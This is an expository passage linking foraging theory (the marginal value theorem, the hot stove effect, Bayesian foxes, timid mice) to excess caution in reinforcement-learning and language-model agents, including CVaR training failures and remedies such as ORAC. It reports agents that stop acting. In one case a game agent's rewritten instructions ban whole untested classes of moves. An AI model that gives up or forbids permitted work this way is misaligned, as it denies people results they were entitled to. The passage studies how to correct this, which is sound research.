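More danger can even make an animal stay longer where it feeds. The opening section's rule for when a bird should leave a berry bush is called the marginal value theorem, and it ignores predators. In *Taking fear back into the Marginal Value Theorem*, Calcagno, Grognard and colleagues (2023) extended the theorem to several kinds of risk and found that different kinds can change the best length of stay in opposite directions.

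Suppose a bird takes 10 minutes to fly between bushes, and after t minutes of eating it has taken a fraction 1 − e^(−t/10) of a bush's berries. With no predators, it gets the most berries per minute overall by staying 11.5 minutes in each bush. Now suppose that distant hawks make it spend half of its time in the bush looking up instead of eating. It should then stay 17.2 minutes and eat for 8.6 of them, because the berries run down more slowly and the bush is worth staying in for longer. Proulx (2024), in *Applying the marginal value theorem when risk affects foraging behavior*, a commentary on the work, notes that harassment by other members of the species would have the same effect. The best length of stay can also increase when predators sometimes force the animal to leave early.

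The risk of death works differently. Calcagno and colleagues measure it in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of dying, and have the animal maximise its gain per micromort instead of per minute. Suppose the bird risks 1 micromort a minute both in flight and in the bush, and its food counts towards its fitness at once. It should again stay in the bush for 11.5 minutes. If the bush becomes twice as dangerous but flying does not, it should leave after 8.6 minutes.

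The bird leaves earlier but accepts more risk on each visit, 17.2 micromorts instead of 11.5. In their *Response Letter* to reviewers, Calcagno and colleagues define boldness as this risk per visit, the danger of the patch multiplied by the best length of stay. They conclude that animals should generally be bolder, in this sense, in riskier habitats. Proulx describes foragers that face death as less bold, probably because they leave sooner. The two descriptions are compatible, but a researcher who timed the visits and one who added up the risk would report opposite results. McNamara and Trimmer use boldness to mean how strong a signal the animal tolerates before it flees.

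### Agents that can wait

The same reasoning gives a prediction for trained agents. Imagine a robot that has to cross a busy warehouse aisle. At each step, it receives a sensor signal drawn from the same bell curves as before, then either crosses or waits. It earns 1 for a safe crossing and nothing for a collision, which ends the episode. The table shows the best threshold for waiting, where a higher number means a bolder robot.

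| What waiting costs | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except discounting (γ = 0.99) | 0.28 | −0.26 |
| A penalty of 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| A penalty of 0.45 | 2.17 | 2.41 |
| One earlier crossing, which it has to repeat | 0.61 | 1.26 |
| The same, but the danger returns to 0.1 after this step | 0.61 | −0.49 |

A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 1% hazard, so it gives the same thresholds as 1% background mortality. Neither discounting nor a small penalty reverses the classical prediction. The robot should become bolder as danger rises only if the danger lasts and waiting either brings a large penalty or makes the robot lose progress that it has to regain in the same danger.

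A robot that becomes more cautious in a more dangerous warehouse may therefore be right or wrong, depending on what it loses by waiting. The table gives the best thresholds, but an experiment would have to show whether training produces them. The experimenter should keep the danger constant within each training run and vary it between runs, since training with only short bursts of danger favors the −0.49 threshold. The experimenter should also measure how strong a warning must be to make the robot wait, rather than how often it waits, because even a robot with the right, bolder threshold waits more often when there is more traffic.

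## How can a sound learner end up too cautious?

In most of these models, the animal knows how dangerous the open is. A young marmot doesn't, and has to find out by going there. It can end up too cautious even if it draws the right conclusions from everything it sees. If it overrates a feeding place, it keeps going back and discovers its mistake, but if it underrates the place, it stays away and never finds out. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and then avoids cold ones too.

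Suppose an option pays 1 with probability 0.8 and loses 3 with probability 0.2. It pays 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 per try on average, while the alternative, a refuge, pays nothing. A learner keeps trying the option until its average payoff falls below zero, then leaves for good. One failure in the first three tries is enough to make it leave, because even two successes and a failure average −1/3. The chance of at least one failure in those tries is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. Learners that succeed three times in a row can survive one later failure but may not survive several. In the long run, 75% of all learners abandon the option, even though it pays more on average than the refuge.

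If the chance of success is only 0.7, the option is worth −0.2 per try, and every learner that follows the same rule eventually gives it up. Learners therefore correct the mistake of keeping a bad option, but never the mistake of abandoning a good one. Denrell and March point out that this produces a bias against risky and novel options, which an observer could mistake for a dislike of risk.

### Trying less often is enough

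Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains even if a poor first impression makes the learner try the option less rather than drop it completely. In one example, payoffs follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner samples two payoffs, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Across learners, the final average has a mean of −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up below zero.

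A sound learner can end up too cautious because later payoffs dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. On average, a first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 after ten more payoffs, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67 after one more. This bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so it is largest for unpredictable options, and it fades as samples accumulate.

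Denrell finds the same bias in learners that give recent payoffs more weight, as many reinforcement-learning algorithms do. These algorithms keep an estimate Q of an option's value and change it to Q + η(R − Q) after a payoff R, where η is the learning rate. If a learner starts with the correct estimate for the option worth 0.2 and η = 0.3, one failure lowers the estimate to −0.76, and the learner leaves. With η = 0.05, the estimate drops only to 0.04, and the learner tries again. Denrell and March note that slower learning generally reduces the bias, but it also makes learners persist longer with options that really are bad.

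A Bayesian learner, which allows for how little evidence it has, does better but can still end up too cautious. Denrell applied the same sampling rule to options whose true values vary around zero. The learners' beliefs are correct on average, but 53.4% of learners believe that their option is worth less than zero, and this rises to 57.7% when payoffs are noisier. The pessimists hold mild beliefs based on a few samples, while the optimists hold stronger beliefs based on more evidence, so the two groups balance and the average belief doesn't reveal the pessimistic majority.

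### A fox that stops digging

A better rule for when to quit might avoid the trap. In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience*, Meacham and Bergstrom (2016) worked out the best possible rule for a fox that keeps coming across burrows. Each burrow holds either a rabbit, worth 1, or a badger, which injures the fox for a payoff of −1 but never kills it. Badgers occupy a quarter of the burrows in good country and three quarters in bad country. The fox starts out thinking that the two kinds of country are equally likely, and it has a 5% chance of dying from other causes at each step. If it walks away from a burrow, it gains nothing and doesn't find out what was inside.

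Each badger triples the odds that the country is bad, and each rabbit divides them by three. After one badger, the fox should think there is a 75% chance that the country is bad. It expects to lose 0.25 at the next burrow but should dig anyway, because it might discover that many profitable burrows lie ahead. Once it has met two more badgers than rabbits, the chance of bad country is 90%, and it should stop for good.

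In good country, the chance that badgers ever get two ahead is (1/3)², or 11.1%. Meacham and Bergstrom report that, after 20 burrows, the same percentage of surviving foxes in good country wrongly believe it is bad. Only 0.2% of foxes in bad country make the opposite mistake.

The table compares the best rule with more and less patient ones, using the same numbers.

| Fox quits when badgers lead by | Foxes that quit in good country | Expected lifetime payoff |
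|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 3.03 |
| 2 | 11% | 3.67 |
| 3 | 3.7% | 3.61 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 3.36 |

A more optimistic fox does worse on average because it wastes effort in bad environments. But waiting until badgers lead by three before leaving lowers the expected payoff by only 1.6% and prevents two thirds of the mistaken exits. A designer who worries about agents that do nothing might accept that loss. *Depression and anxiety* (Bergstrom and Meacham, 2016) explains that natural selection instead favours the rule with the highest average payoff, even if that rule serves some unlucky individuals badly.

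Foxes likely to live longer should give up less easily. If the risk of dying from other causes falls to 1% per step, the best rule is to wait until badgers lead by four, and only 1.2% of foxes quit wrongly. For a trained agent, this corresponds to raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.99. In the earlier example of an agent rewarded for finishing a task, heavier discounting made the agent bolder. Here it makes the agent more cautious, because exploring lowers expected reward now and raises it later.

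When Meacham and Bergstrom varied the other numbers in the model, mistaken pessimism tended to become more common as badgers did more harm relative to the value of a rabbit, or as good country contained more badgers. Its frequency changes in jumps because a fox gives up after a whole number of bad results. Mistaken pessimism was more common than mistaken optimism in over 93% of the combinations of badger frequencies they tried.

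In a second version, the fox can listen before it digs. Badgers are much louder than rabbits in good country but only slightly louder in bad country, so the fox has to learn how much noise should worry it. In both kinds of country, a fifth of burrows hold badgers, and the harm from a badger is now 19 times the benefit of a rabbit. After 20 burrows, 8.8% of foxes in good country think they are in bad country, and 4.5% of foxes in bad country think they are in good country. No fox stays wrong forever, because it hears something at every burrow whether or not it digs. But a fox that avoids moderately noisy burrows learns only slowly that most of them hold rabbits.

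### When conditions can change

The fox's country stays either good or bad for the fox's whole life, but *Adaptive learning can result in a failure to profit from good conditions* (Trimmer, Higginson and colleagues, 2015) studies inactivity in a world that changes. At each step, an individual either rests, for a payoff of 0, or tries, for a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and -1 if it fails. It succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 20% of the time in bad ones. The chance that conditions switch is either 0.4 or 0.01 per step, and the individual has to work out which rate applies.

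A resting individual no longer stays stuck forever, because it has reason to suspect that conditions have improved. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that conditions are good. After one step of rest, it should raise that estimate to 41% if conditions switch quickly, but only to 6% if they switch slowly.

Under the best rule, these shares of individuals are trying at any given time:

| Conditions | Switching slowly | Switching quickly |
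|---|---|---|
| Good | 91% | 68% |
| Bad | 18% | 61% |

Even when conditions are good and likely to stay good, 9% of individuals are idle. For most of them, conditions improved only recently, and nearly all will eventually try again if the improvement lasts.

How long an individual rests depends on experiences from long before it gave up. After 20 successes, a few failures lead to a long rest, because the successes suggest that conditions rarely change and the failures suggest that they have just turned bad. After only five successes, the same failures suggest that conditions change more often, so the individual tries again sooner. This assumes that conditions are as likely to switch from bad to good as from good to bad. Trimmer and colleagues point out that without this assumption, a long run of success could instead suggest that conditions are generally good and make the individual less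 likely to give up.

### Why signs of safety can be more useful than alarms

An animal could correct its mistake more easily if it could learn about danger without leaving its refuge. Luttbeg, Ferrari and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Cues Can Give Prey More Valuable Information Than Danger Cues*, asked what kind of information would help most. Danger cues, which probably include the sight of a nearby predator, measure risk most precisely when it is high. Safety cues are most precise when risk is low. They may include other prey feeding or singing in the open, since prey stop doing this when risk is even moderate.

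In the model, risk varies between 0 and 1 over 20 steps, and an animal that survives to the end has offspring in proportion to the food it has found. Halfway through, it should hide whenever it estimates the risk at more than about 0.4. It then gains nothing from learning whether the risk is 0.6 or 0.9, because it hides either way. More precise information about low risks can change its behaviour, so animals that paid attention to safety cues generally did better. Real animals may use safety cues too. Crabs ate fewer clams than usual when experimenters played the sounds of predatory fish, but more than usual when the sounds were of foraging shrimp.

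The advantage is larger when predators are more dangerous or the animal has more assets to protect. It shrinks when the animal turns food into offspring immediately, because dying then takes away none of its past gains. It can reverse if starvation is likely, since the animal should then feed at most levels of risk and mainly needs to recognise the worst ones.

A trained agent that hides from every warning should benefit more from a sensor that reliably recognises safe situations than from a better alarm, though this is only a prediction. The benefit may be modest if the agent keeps the reward it has already earned, like an animal that breeds as it feeds.

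### A dead animal learns nothing

The fox can become too pessimistic because it survives its encounters with badgers. If badgers killed the foxes they hurt, the surviving foxes would be biased toward optimism instead. Suppose the option that succeeds 80% of the time caused death when it failed, rather than a loss of 3. After ten tries, 11% of the animals would be alive, and they would have seen only successes. Judging only by their own experience, they would conclude that the option was completely safe.

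In *Co-Evolution of Social Learning and Evolutionary Preparedness in Dangerous Environments*, Lindström, Selbing and Olsson (2016) simulated populations of 100 agents that chose among ten options. Up to seven of the options were dangerous, each with a 50% chance of killing an agent that chose it. The simulation removed dead agents before they could learn from the choice that killed them, so no agent could learn from its own experience that an option was deadly. An agent could avoid such an option only through an inborn aversion or by watching another agent die. Some parents could pass on what they had learned, but they could warn their offspring about deadly options only if they had also watched others. Inborn preferences greatly reduced deaths but generally also reduced the food that agents collected.

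An animal's excessive fear of a deadly predator therefore has to come from inheritance, from watching others or from attacks that it survived. A trained agent can also acquire such a fear from the fatal failures themselves. When a simulated drone crashes, the episode ends, but the training algorithm uses the crash to adjust the policy before starting another episode. Termination counts as death in the return, but the agent can still learn from it, as an animal can from a badger bite. The agent in the opening section that stopped moving under a strict safety limit may have become too cautious in this way.

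### Learning across episodes and within one

An agent can learn on two timescales. A training algorithm changes the policy across many episodes, and some policies also let the agent respond to what happens within a single episode. The fox learns within its lifetime, using a rule that natural selection shaped over many lifetimes. Training is roughly analogous to natural selection, and an episode to a lifetime.

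An algorithm that learns across episodes can avoid becoming too cautious if it collects enough experience before it changes the policy. In the first example, nearly half of the learners gave up the option within three tries. If an algorithm judges the option after 100 tries, the option's average result is below zero only about 9% of the time. But 100 tries of the bad version, which has a 0.7 chance of success, lose 20 on average.

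Even a long training run can't correct an agent's belief about an action it never tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually opens a lock. After a few failures, the agent must decide whether to keep trying the key or switch to a hammer. The researchers varied how often the model's training text showed the hammer at the right moment, from once in 23 decisions to once in 23,000. A model that copied the lowest rate would have only about a 4% chance of trying the hammer even once in 1,000 such decisions, and reinforcement learning can't reward the hammer's success if the model never tries it.

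Within an episode, language-model agents often settle on an option too early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents decided 50 times which of two other agents to give a task. They usually committed to one within the first few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one and never reconsidered. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) gives an example closer to the hot stove. An agent playing a game about gems tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. The system rewrote the agent's instructions between episodes, and a later version prohibited all higher-tier fusion, including combinations the agent had not tested. The agent's score levelled off at 83, though fusion might not have raised it.

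Training across episodes does not necessarily fix this. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on many bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The trained models did much better on average and roughly matched standard exploration algorithms, but they were more likely than the untrained models to stop exploring early and fail badly. As with the foxes, a rule with a high average payoff can still leave some individuals stuck.

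These experiments mostly involve choosing the wrong option rather than avoiding danger. The same mistake produces excess caution if the agent drops a risky option and keeps a refuge.

### Forced exploration and optimism

The most direct remedy is to make the agent try what it avoids. Meacham and Bergstrom compare this to exposure therapy, in which people with anxiety disorders face what they fear and learn that it is harmless. For a trained agent, the usual method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the one that looks best.

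With ε = 0.1 and two actions, a fox that had given up would still dig at one burrow in 20. This would help it little, since it can expect to live only about 20 more steps. A training run with millions of steps gives an agent far more chances to correct itself this way, but the agent also keeps trying options that really are bad. Forced exploration is also unsuitable where failure does lasting damage, which is a reason to do it in a simulator.

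An agent that expects to be forced to explore may explore less on its own. In Trimmer and colleagues' model, an individual that has failed many times rests for 13 steps between attempts. If it expects to be forced to try half of the time but never is, it rests for 44 steps, because it expects the forced attempts to provide information. A designer who trains an agent with forced exploration and then removes the forcing could create the same problem, at least if the agent has learned to rely on it.

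Optimism works differently, by giving the agent a reason to return to options that it has hardly tried. The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm picks the option with the highest value of

Q + C√(ln t / n)

where Q is the option's average payoff so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, t is the total number of choices and C sets the size of the bonus. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) works through a case with ten past choices and C = 0.5. Two options have the same estimated value of 0.10, but one has two tries behind it and the other has four. Their scores are 0.64 and 0.48, so the algorithm prefers the less familiar one.

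The exploration bonus has to be large enough for the penalties in the task. Suppose an agent tries the +1 or −3 option once, fails, and retreats to a refuge that it knows gives no reward. It tries the option again when C√(ln t) exceeds 3. With C = 2, this happens at the tenth choice. With C = 1, it takes about 8,100 choices, and with C = 0.5 it takes more than 10¹⁵. A bonus that works well in a task with mild penalties may therefore be useless in one with severe penalties. Optimism is also harder to combine with a risk-averse training objective.

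Telling a language model to explore may not be enough to make it explore well. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often commit early to poor options when the prompt doesn't explicitly ask them to explore. But in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces and still stayed closer to what they had already tried than almost any other method did. The researchers conclude that the models tried to explore but were bad at it.

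None of these remedies will help if inaction is the best policy for the reward the designer wrote. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching tool, shows how to check by comparing what an agent learned with the best policy for its reward. In its grid world, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a pit. When the researchers set the reward for falling into a pit to +5, the agent ended up in a pit in all ten training runs, but they calculated that the best policy still went to the goal unless the pit reward was above about 7.77. The agent kept falling into the nearer pits before it could learn what the goal was worth. The same comparison works for an agent that does nothing. If the best policy is to act, better exploration may get it moving, but if the best policy is also to do nothing, the designer has to change the reward.

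## What happens when risk aversion is built into the training objective?

An agent with accurate beliefs can still refuse a good gamble if its designer trains it to care mainly about bad outcomes. Designers may want this where failures are serious, as in driving or surgery. One popular objective is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes:

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q_u du

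Here q_u is the u-quantile, the value that the return falls below with probability u. CVaR equals the mean when α is 1 and approaches the worst possible outcome as α falls towards 0 (Gagne and Dayan, 2021, *Two steps to risk sensitivity*).

Suppose waiting loses 10 points for certain, while acting earns 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 50 otherwise.

| α | CVaR of waiting | CVaR of acting |
|---|---|---|
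| 1 | −10 | 92.5 |
| 0.5 | −10 | 85 |
| 0.1 | −10 | 25 |
| 0.05 | −10 | −50 |

At α = 0.5, the worst half of the outcomes from acting consists of the 5% that lose 50 and another 45% that earn 100. Their average is (0.05 × −50 + 0.45 × 100)/0.5 = 85, so the agent acts. At α = 0.05, only the losses count, so the agent waits, even though waiting is 102.5 points worse on average. The agent switches between acting and waiting at an α of about 0.068, so a small change in α near that value can make an active agent passive.

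The same numbers come from dividing the chance of failure by α, capped at 100%, and taking an ordinary average. At α = 0.5, the 5% chance of failure becomes 10%, and 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 is again 85. An agent with accurate beliefs and α = 0.5 therefore chooses like a risk-neutral agent that thinks failure is twice as likely as it is. This makes it hard to tell from an agent's choices whether it is risk-averse or pessimistic.

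### Foraging animals don't need the extra aversion

In foraging theory, caution comes from maximising expected fitness, an average that already counts the offspring an animal loses by dying. An animal that also gave extra weight to bad outcomes would be too cautious to maximise that average.

An animal with a 1% chance of dying at each foraging step maximizes its expected payoff by stopping at 99 units. If it instead judges each step by the worst 5% of outcomes, death makes up a fifth of those outcomes. With x units, it then values another step at 0.8(x + 1) rather than 0.99(x + 1), so it stops at 4 units. It has a 96% chance of getting there alive, but its expected payoff is only 3.8, compared with 36.6 for stopping at 99.

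In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen and Dayan (2025) acknowledge the appeal of α = 1 as a standard for rational choice but suggest why some animals might depart from it. Cautious animals can learn by watching bolder ones, and they may do better if there are dangers that none of them has anticipated.

A designer may also have good reason to care about more than the average. *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative* (Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a patient who will have only one or two knee replacements, and who may care more about the range of possible results than the average over hundreds of operations. The agent that waits in the example above is too cautious if the designer wanted a good average and chose a low α only to be safe, but not if the designer wants to protect against the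 worst 5% of outcomes.

### Objectives that favour giving up

Variance is another common measure of risk. In *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty for volatility from the expected return. To calculate the penalty, they take the squared difference between the reward at each step and its average at that step, add these up over the episode, and multiply the expected total by a risk-aversion coefficient, β.

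In the single-choice example, the variance from acting is about 1,069. With β = 0.1, acting scores 92.5 − 106.9 = −14.4, which is worse than the loss of 10 from waiting, so the agent waits. But the penalty also applies to unusually high payoffs. Suppose acting paid nothing with probability 0.95 and 100 otherwise. Acting would always turn out better than waiting, but it would score 5 − 47.5 = −42.5, so the agent would still wait. CVaR can't lead to this mistake, because an option that always pays more also has a better average over its worst outcomes.

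Cacciamani and colleagues tested their objective on a small grid. The agent loses 1 point per step, earns 35 for reaching a green cell and loses 35 for entering a red one. Either kind of cell ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 35 steps, and 8% of the time the agent makes a random move instead of the one it chose. With little risk aversion, the best policy is to take the shortest route to the green cell, through a narrow gap between red ones.

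One might expect a strongly risk-averse agent to wander near the edge of the grid, far from the red cells. This would cost it 35 points over a full episode, though, and more if a random move eventually took it into a red cell. The best policy is instead to head straight for a red cell and lose the 35 points at once. Hiding fails here because it costs as much as the disaster. If each step cost much less, staying far from the red cells would presumably be best. (A cost per step can have a similar effect on an agent that simply maximises its expected reward.)

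Moderate aversion also produces odd behaviour. The agent still goes through the gap but then spends two extra moves next to the green cell. Random moves make it uncertain whether the agent can arrive by the fourth step, but it can reliably arrive by the sixth, so the later reward is more predictable. With a version of the objective that penalises unexpectedly high rewards less, the agent takes a longer, safer route to the goal at fairly high levels of aversion, but at the highest levels it still heads for a red cell.

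These policies were calculated directly, not learned by trial and error, so poor exploration cannot explain them. A better training algorithm would only find the same policies more reliably.

CVaR can also make an agent give up if it applies the same α at every step. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent with α = 0.1 has a 90% chance of earning 2 points and a 10% chance of reaching a fork. At the fork, it can take 0 for certain or accept a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. Before it sets out, the agent plans to gamble, because the worst 10% of outcomes are those that pass through the fork, and the gamble is worth 0.7 on average. Once it reaches the fork, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes consists only of the loss of 2, so the agent takes the 0, which is more cautious than it had planned.

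An agent can avoid such reversals by adjusting α as it goes, so that it sticks to its original plan. It can also use nested CVaR, which calculates CVaR at each step from the next step's CVaR rather than from the whole range of final outcomes. Nested CVaR keeps the agent's plans consistent, but its risk aversion compounds with each step. If a disaster requires three unlucky events in a row, each with a 10% chance, its true probability is one in 1,000, but nested CVaR with α = 0.1 treats it as certain. In another of Gagne and Dayan's examples, an agent using nested CVaR accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid an extremely small chance of losing 5.

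### Training that discards the successes

Sometimes an agent never learns an active policy even though that policy scores best on the risk-averse objective. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) traced one such failure to the usual way of training for CVaR.

In a task called the guarded maze, the agent loses 1 point per step, up to 32, and earns 16 for reaching a target. A short path passes through a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and takes an average of 32 points from the agent. A longer path avoids the zone. The expected loss to the guard on the short path is only 6.4 points, so this path has the highest average return. At α = 0.05, the short path is judged by the worst quarter of encounters with the guard, in which the agent loses an average of about 76 points to the guard. An agent that never reaches the target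 loses only 32, so it scores better on this measure than one that takes the short path, and an agent that takes the long path scores better than either.

The usual algorithm is a form of policy gradient, which runs a batch of episodes and then adjusts the probabilities of the actions the agent took. With 400 episodes and α = 0.05, training proceeds like this:

1. The algorithm keeps the 20 episodes with the lowest returns and discards the other 380.
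2. It sets a cutoff, q, at the highest return among the 20.
3. For each of the 20, it makes the agent's actions less likely in proportion to q − R, where R is the return of that episode.

If some of the 20 episodes include a guard that imposes a large penalty, the agent learns to avoid the short path. But the episodes in which it succeeds by taking the long path are among the other 380, so they don't affect what it learns. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". For even one success to count, fewer than 5% of the episodes in the batch would have to fail, so the agent would already need to be very good at the task.

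The problem gets worse when the agent no longer meets the guard. In each of the 20 worst episodes, it then wanders without reaching anything and gets a return of exactly −32. The cutoff q is also −32, so q − R is zero for all 20 episodes and the algorithm changes nothing. This vanishing gradient can leave the agent stuck for the rest of training. Greenberg and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, the chance of escaping within a million updates is less than one in 10 million.

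In their experiment, the agent took the long path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these was ever among the worst 5%, so the algorithm discarded the evidence from them. This differs from the hot stove effect, in which a learner stops trying a good option.

Greenberg and colleagues solved the problem with two changes. They started training at α = 1 and gradually lowered it to 0.05, so that early successes counted, and they made guards with high penalties more common during training. With only the gradual lowering of α, the agent took the short path. With only the extra guards, it remained blind to success. With both changes, it learned the long path. The second change requires control over the dangers in the training environment, which a designer has in a simulator but often lacks elsewhere.

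Blindness to success can make an agent so cautious that it does worse on the objective it was trained to optimize. In one driving task, the agent had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. The standard CVaR agent, trained with α = 0.01, stayed too far back, and its average return over the worst 1% of episodes was lower than that of an agent trained without risk aversion.

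### Borrowing a bolder policy

In *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) observe that an agent often needs to be careful in only a few places. A cautious driver, for example, can drive like anyone else on an empty motorway. Their agent therefore combines two policies, a risk-neutral one and an adjustable one, and learns how much to rely on each in every state.

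They tested it in a similar maze with α = 0.1. The agent loses 1 point per step for up to 100 steps and gains 10 for reaching the goal. One cell on the short path adds a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30. The worst 10% of these random amounts average about −53, so the short path has a CVaR of roughly −50. An agent that never reaches the goal scores −100. Doing nothing is therefore the worst of the three options on either measure, unlike in the original maze, and an agent that does it has failed to learn.

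The standard CVaR agent failed in this way because its gradient vanished. The mixed agent learned to take the safe path, and it relied on the adjustable policy mainly near the start, where the two paths separate. But it had a considerable advantage, because the researchers gave it a good risk-neutral policy for this maze in advance. That policy reached the goal often enough that the agent's worst episodes no longer all had the same return.

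In two harder tasks, simulated robots earned reward for moving away from their starting point, with very noisy rewards on one side. The standard CVaR agents always finished close to where they started, while the mixed agents moved off in the safe direction. The standard agents' result may not be learned inactivity, even though it resembles it. A later paper, *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026), left these two robots out because policies could earn high returns while wandering near the start, so a robot that finishes there has not necessarily given up on reward.

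### The agent that takes neither path

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) returns to the guarded maze with a different kind of objective. The agent maximises its expected reward while keeping a separate cost, averaged over the worst 5% of episodes, within a limit of 5. The short path has a cost of 2 without a guard and 20 with one, and the long path always has a cost of 4. When a guard is present in 15% of episodes, the short path's cost averages 4.7 over all episodes, which is within the limit, but 20 over the worst 5%, so the long path is the best policy that satisfies the limit. Staying away from both paths also satisfies it, but the agent then never earns the 16 points for reaching the goal.

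McCarthy and colleagues trained WCSAC, an existing risk-averse algorithm, ten times at each of two guard probabilities. Some of the agents got stuck and took neither path. The researchers think these agents overestimated the cost of the long path and so explored it too little to learn that it was safe. On this account, risk aversion makes the agent too cautious by distorting its beliefs, even though the objective itself favours going to the goal.

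One remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), makes the agent optimistic while it explores but leaves the risk-averse objective unchanged. It trains several estimators of reward and cost and uses their disagreement as a sign of how little the agent knows. When choosing where to explore, it raises the reward estimate and lowers the cost estimate in proportion to this disagreement. Suppose two estimators put the cost of the long path at 5 and 9. The average of 7 is over the limit. In this maze, ORAC subtracts twice the standard deviation of 2, which gives an optimistic estimate of 3, so the agent has reason to try the path. As the agent gains experience, the estimators should come to agree and the optimism should fade.

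| Chance of a guard | WCSAC runs that found the long path | ORAC runs that found the long path |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Ten runs are too few to say much about either row alone, but 18 successes out of 20 against 9 out of 20 is unlikely to be luck. In early experiments, agents got stuck in one corner of the maze, so the researchers added a 1-point bonus there for both algorithms to encourage exploration of the long path.

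ORAC also did better in a simulation of a building's energy supply, where the agent has to keep the temperature comfortable through random power cuts. Both algorithms stayed within the limit on discomfort in the worst 5% of episodes, but ORAC put about 8% less strain on the electricity grid, as measured by the reward, so the more cautious agent had been giving up reward unnecessarily. However, ORAC does not guarantee safety during training.

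Exploring optimistically to find a cautious policy is an older idea. Keramati and colleagues shifted probability from an action's worst outcomes to the best possible one, by an amount proportional to 1/√n after n tries, so a shift of 25% after four tries would fall to 5% after 100. Their agents found good CVaR policies substantially faster than agents with simpler exploration, including in simulations of diabetes and HIV treatment.

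### Learning from every episode

Luo and Delage use the discarded episodes instead of changing how the agent explores. By the formula at the start of this section, CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. They therefore train on a weighted sum of the usual CVaR and this average. The two are equal, so the agent's objective stays the same, but the average gives the algorithm another way to improve the policy.

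Quantiles have the advantage that an agent can estimate them one step at a time. It estimates the quantiles of its return from one state using the reward it gets there and its estimated quantiles for the next state, so it can learn from every step of every episode. When the agent reaches the goal, it raises its estimates for the states along the way, which helps it choose better actions in those states in later episodes.

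The researchers tested the method in the 2024 maze with α = 0.1 and 20 episodes per update, so standard CVaR training used only two of them. Across ten runs, the standard agent again failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new one quickly learned to take the safe path. The strongest competing method in the maze was return capping, which keeps every episode but treats any return above a cap as equal to the cap. It also reached the goal but did not take the safe path in every run, even though the researchers gave it the correct cap, which a designer would not usually know.

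In a second task, the agent had to land a spacecraft, and landing on the right added a random reward with a mean of zero. Only the agent trained with quantiles came close to always landing on the left. In a third task, balancing a pole, the standard CVaR agent learned slowly but did become properly risk-averse, so blindness to success doesn't always prevent an agent from learning to avoid risk. Luo and Delage have not proved that their quantile updates always lead to the best policy.

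### Timid mice and brave mice

Shen and Dayan used CVaR to explain why some animals are more cautious than others. They reanalysed an experiment by Akiti and colleagues, who put an unfamiliar object in an arena that 26 mice already knew. The object was harmless and brought no reward. All the mice first approached it cautiously, with their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice later approached confidently, with their tails exposed, visited often for a while and then lost interest. Five intermediate mice also began to approach confidently but kept visiting at about the same rate. The other nine, the timid mice, never approached confidently.

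In Shen and Dayan's model, a mouse weighs its curiosity about the object against the chance that a predator will detect it. It believes that detection becomes more likely the longer it stays, and it revises this belief after each safe visit. Its curiosity declines while it explores and slowly recovers in a safe place called the nest. A confident approach satisfies curiosity faster but makes a predator's attack more likely to be fatal. The mouse maximises a nested conditional value at risk (CVaR), whose parameter α can also make it more or less cautious.

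In the fitted models, timid and brave mice had similar beliefs about the hazard of a short visit, but timid mice expected longer visits to be much more dangerous than brave mice did. The timid mice also held their beliefs more firmly and had a lower α.

The more firmly a mouse holds its belief about danger, the more safe visits it needs to change it. As an invented example, suppose two mice both start with a 25% estimate of the chance of detection per visit. One treats this as if it had seen one detection in four visits, and the other as if it had seen 25 in 100. After ten safe visits, the first mouse lowers its estimate to 1 in 14, or 7%, but the second lowers it only to 25 in 110, or 23%. A timid mouse in the model loses its curiosity before it has made enough visits to change its mind, and then mostly stays away. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring. It resembles the hot stove effect,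 except that the mouse never has a bad experience.

The model predicts that even the most timid mice would eventually approach confidently, since every visit is safe, but the experiment was too short to show whether they do.

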